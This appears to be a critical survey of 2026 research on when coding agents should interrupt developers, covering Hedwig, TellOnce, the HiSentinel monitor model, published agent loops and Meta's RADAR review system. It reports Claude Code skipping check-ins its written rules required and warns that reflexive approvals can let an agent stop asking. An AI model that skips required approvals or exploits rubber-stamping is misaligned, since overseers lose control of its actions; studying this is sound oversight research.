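In the first session, the agent asks to read three files, and the developer grants lasting access to them. Before editing, the model asks on its own which of two designs a new function should follow. The developer chooses one and tells the agent to interrupt less for low-risk internal changes but to keep asking about public interfaces and security. The developer then approves the plan, the agent makes the change, and the tests pass. The closing summary lists three check-ins triggered by Hedwig's policy and one by the model.

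The second session extends the same feature. Hedwig no longer asks for permission to read, and it adds the earlier design guidance to the model's instructions, so the model does not repeat its design question. The developer still approves the plan and one request to write. The total falls from four check-ins to three because of the stored guidance, not the learned score.

A developer who loses confidence can revoke trust in one area, such as the public interface. Hedwig then asks about every future change there, regardless of past approvals, and the rest of its history stays unchanged.

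### A test with invented developers

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two programming tasks that involved 11 file changes. They invented 20 past decisions for a cautious developer, who refuses changes to public interfaces, and 20 for a permissive one, who approves almost everything. Hedwig learned from these decisions, while Claude Code received each developer's preferences as written rules. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which changes should have prompted a question.

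| Developer and tool | Check-ins | Necessary ones made | Unnecessary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious, Claude Code with written rules | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive, Hedwig | 4 | none needed | 4 |
| Permissive, Claude Code with written rules | 0 | none needed | 0 |

Claude Code failed to ask about two changes that its rules explicitly told it to ask about, so code that enforces a preference can be more dependable than a written request. For the permissive developer, though, a few lines of written rules worked better than Hedwig's learning. Each condition ran once, and the counts leave out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts.

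Shukla and colleagues explain that increasing a weight pushes Hedwig towards automatic approval. After training, however, the weight on risky kinds of change had risen by 0.24 for the cautious developer and fallen by 0.33 for the permissive one, the opposite of what their preferences call for. Either the explanation has the sign backwards for this feature, or training on 15 examples moved the weights in the wrong direction.

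The larger difficulty is that a high approval rate may not reflect careful review. In this test, Hedwig inferred that a developer wanted fewer check-ins once they had approved at least 90% of past actions. But Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. A tired developer who clicks through everything would therefore cause Hedwig to stop asking. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes, but nobody has tested whether it can distinguish considered approvals from reflexive ones.

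No formal user study of Hedwig exists, so its effect on real developers' interruptions, time and code quality is unknown. Shukla and colleagues call the tool a working prototype and propose a controlled lab study next.

### One correction, reused

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is designed to turn a developer's correction into a rule for later work. It relies on corrections that people make anyway after noticing that an agent has done something they dislike, so it doesn't ask the developer anything.

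A language model first judges whether the correction should last. A request to be detailed "from now on" updates the stored rule, but a request to be detailed "this time" does not. The model also records where the rule applies and any exceptions. It then writes a check, such as whether temporary files remain when the agent finishes, along with examples that follow the rule and examples that break it. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. TellOnce activates the check only if the labels match those answers and the check gives the right result on every example. In later tasks, the check can reject an action before it happens or send the result back for revision up to three times.

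The checks matter because agents often fail to follow rules they are given. Zhou, Guo and colleagues took 29 preferences from one user's history with coding agents and tested six models on 19 tasks. The models followed 31.6% of the preferences without reminders, 42.5% with Mem0, an existing memory tool, and 54.0% when they received the relevant rules as text. With both the rules and the checks, they followed 70.1%.

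The main experiment used simulated users, who corrected the agent during a set of learning tasks and then gave no further corrections. On ClawArena, a benchmark of tasks in which information changes over time, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a user's preference in 39.2% of rounds with TellOnce, compared with 81.5% with the best competing memory system. Task scores were about the same. Even with TellOnce, a user who objected to every lapse would often have to correct the agent again.

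The gains on code are smaller. After learning from 60 tasks in *SWE-Together*, the agents attempted 49 new ones. With TellOnce, the quality score of the first version they delivered rose from 37.0 to 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 36.4 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. After further conversation with the simulated user, Sol's final score was 5.4 points higher than without TellOnce, but Luna's was only 0.6 higher. Zhou, Guo and colleagues did not measure how much time the rules saved people.

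TellOnce can misjudge how widely a correction applies. If a developer forbids new libraries during one repair and TellOnce treats this as a rule for the whole project, the agent may later write hundreds of lines by hand to avoid a library the developer would have welcomed. The developer may not learn why the agent did this. The checks also use extra computing, and the comparisons did not control for this.

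### A small model that steps in first

HiSentinel uses a small language model to watch the agent in place of a person. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the model to read each action before it runs and either allow it, redirect the agent with a short explanation of the problem, or pause and ask a person one specific question. The model is meant to pause when the agent lacks information, permission or a preference that only the person can supply.

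The training data consist of 6,923 moments from recorded agent sessions. GPT-5.5 labelled each moment, and human reviewers rejected a quarter of the interventions it proposed, mostly because the agent was already recovering. Zhao and colleagues trained a larger model that had access to what happened next in each recording. They trained the small model, which is given only what came before, to imitate the larger model's judgements.

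The table shows results for the larger of two versions of HiSentinel. The first benchmark has 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the second has 100 tasks with important details removed.

| Agent's model | Solved, 50 complete tasks | Tokens per task (millions) | Solved, 100 incomplete tasks | Tokens per task (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% → 66% | 0.26 → 0.41 | 58% → 61% | 0.47 → 0.82 |
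| Qwen3-Coder | 30% → 44% | 0.29 → 0.43 | 23% → 33% | 0.26 → 0.39 |
| Devstral | 20% → 30% | 1.16 → 1.34 | 19% → 27% | 1.25 → 1.44 |

With HiSentinel, Sonnet 4.6 solved three more of the complete tasks but used 58% more tokens. Even if those three were the only results that changed, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25, so chance could easily explain the gain. The evidence for Qwen3-Coder is better (p of about 0.04), since it solved eight tasks that it failed without HiSentinel and failed only one that it solved without it. The scores are also sensitive to small changes. When Zhao and colleagues reused some of the small model's earlier calculations to save computing, the small model made nearly the same decisions on identical inputs, but Qwen3-Coder solved 18 of the 50 tasks instead of 22.

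HiSentinel intervened 242 times on those 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, about five times per task. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of the interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. In one helpful case, the agent was about to add a branch of code that did nothing, so the unwanted warnings would have continued. HiSentinel blocked the edit and pointed out the problem, and the agent moved the check to the right place.

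A simulated user answered the pauses, as in HiL-Bench. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of the 242 interventions were pauses, so the experiment does not show how often HiSentinel would pause to ask a developer.

Hedwig may also fail to ask when it should. Because pauses are rare in ordinary recordings, the researchers added examples from *SWE-chat* in which the agent had asked the developer a question. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The added examples show when an agent had detected that it needed help, but the harmful cases are those in which it had not.

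### Approval for steps that are hard to undo

Some developers write the whole procedure in advance as a "loop", a set of reusable instructions that tells an agent what to work towards, how to check its result and when to stop. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) studied 50 published loops and found that 36% include human approval, mostly before steps that are destructive, affect production systems, cost money or reach outside the project. Only one loop relies on a person as its main way of checking the work, while 70% use tests or fixed rules.

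These loops can also hand control back when the agent is blocked, stops making progress or runs out of budget, and 74% explicitly define such end states. People still start 78% of the loops by hand. The practice has therefore reduced people's routine checking of results faster than it has reduced manual launches.

A fixed list of risky steps is easy to understand and doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But, like a permission prompt, it can miss steps that look harmless but take the work in the wrong direction. Macedo classified the loops alone and ran none of them, so the 36% reflects what people publish and doesn't measure whether the approvals prevented harm or saved time.

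Macedo proposes that future studies measure cost per accepted change, meaning the tokens or money spent divided by the number of changes that pass checking. The formula should also include people's time. In a hypothetical case, a loop uses $40 of computing to produce 30 changes and a developer accepts 10, so computing costs $4 per accepted change. If the developer takes three hours to read all 30, at $100 an hour, the total cost is $34 per accepted change.

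### Interruptions, time and results

| Tool or practice | What brings a person in | Interruptions | Human time | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | A rule, a low score or the model's own doubt | Counted, for invented developers | Not measured | Not compared |
| TellOnce | The person notices a mistake | Fewer repeated mistakes to correct, with simulated users | Not measured | Task scores similar, or somewhat better on code |
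| HiSentinel | A small model judges that only a person can help | Pauses not reported separately | Not measured | More tasks solved |
| Published loops | A step on a fixed list, or a named end state | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Interrupting people less often does not always save time. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which did not involve programming, people with intermediate checkpoints answered more requests but finished sooner. They had less to look through at each confirmation, so each was quicker, and the agent had less work to redo. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its error early and 2% when it made it in the middle, but added 4.5% when it made it late.

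Finishing a task sooner also doesn't necessarily mean it took less attention. Across all trials, people spent about 54 seconds confirming results and looking for errors, and the agent's execution took the other 78% of the time. Much of the time saved was execution time, when a developer could have been doing something else. Checkpoints increased the time spent confirming, so the attention each task required may not have fallen.

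### Selective review at Meta

No trial published by early December 2026 appears to have randomly assigned real software tasks to selective or uniform checkpoints. Yan tested both with people, but on everyday tasks. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence from software, describing the deployment of a system called RADAR. Meta built RADAR because AI had helped raise changes per developer by 51% in a year, and reviewers were falling behind.

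RADAR decides whether a finished change needs a human reviewer. It first excludes sensitive code and automated sources with a poor record. A model trained on past changes then estimates the risk of a production incident, and a language model reviews the code and must rate its confidence that the code is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. A change that fails any step goes to a person. Changes written by people face a stricter risk limit, which by default admits only the 5% with the lowest risk scores. Changes from some types of source skip steps, such as mechanical edits whose method Meta has already approved.

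RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Engineers later reversed the changes it merged a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of that gap could come from how RADAR selects changes. Adams and colleagues give an example, with less strict selection than RADAR's, in which the riskiest 10% of changes account for 60% of incidents. The other 90% would then have an incident rate about 13 times lower than the riskiest group, even if people reviewed every change in both.

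Meta also relaxed the risk limit so that the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not harm safety, but they report reversal and incident rates for the whole period, not separately for before and after the switch.

The time figures are hard to interpret too. The median time a change spent in review was 35% lower with RADAR than with human reviewers. Adams and colleagues also report that the time from publishing a change to closing it fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. Both figures measure how long changes waited, not how long reviewers spent on them. RADAR must have saved reviewers some reading, but nobody has measured how much, or whether they used the time to examine riskier changes more carefully.

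Meta could measure what the skipped reviews are worth by having people also review a random sample of the changes that RADAR would approve. It could then compare later reversals, incidents and time spent on review between those changes and the ones RADAR approved alone.
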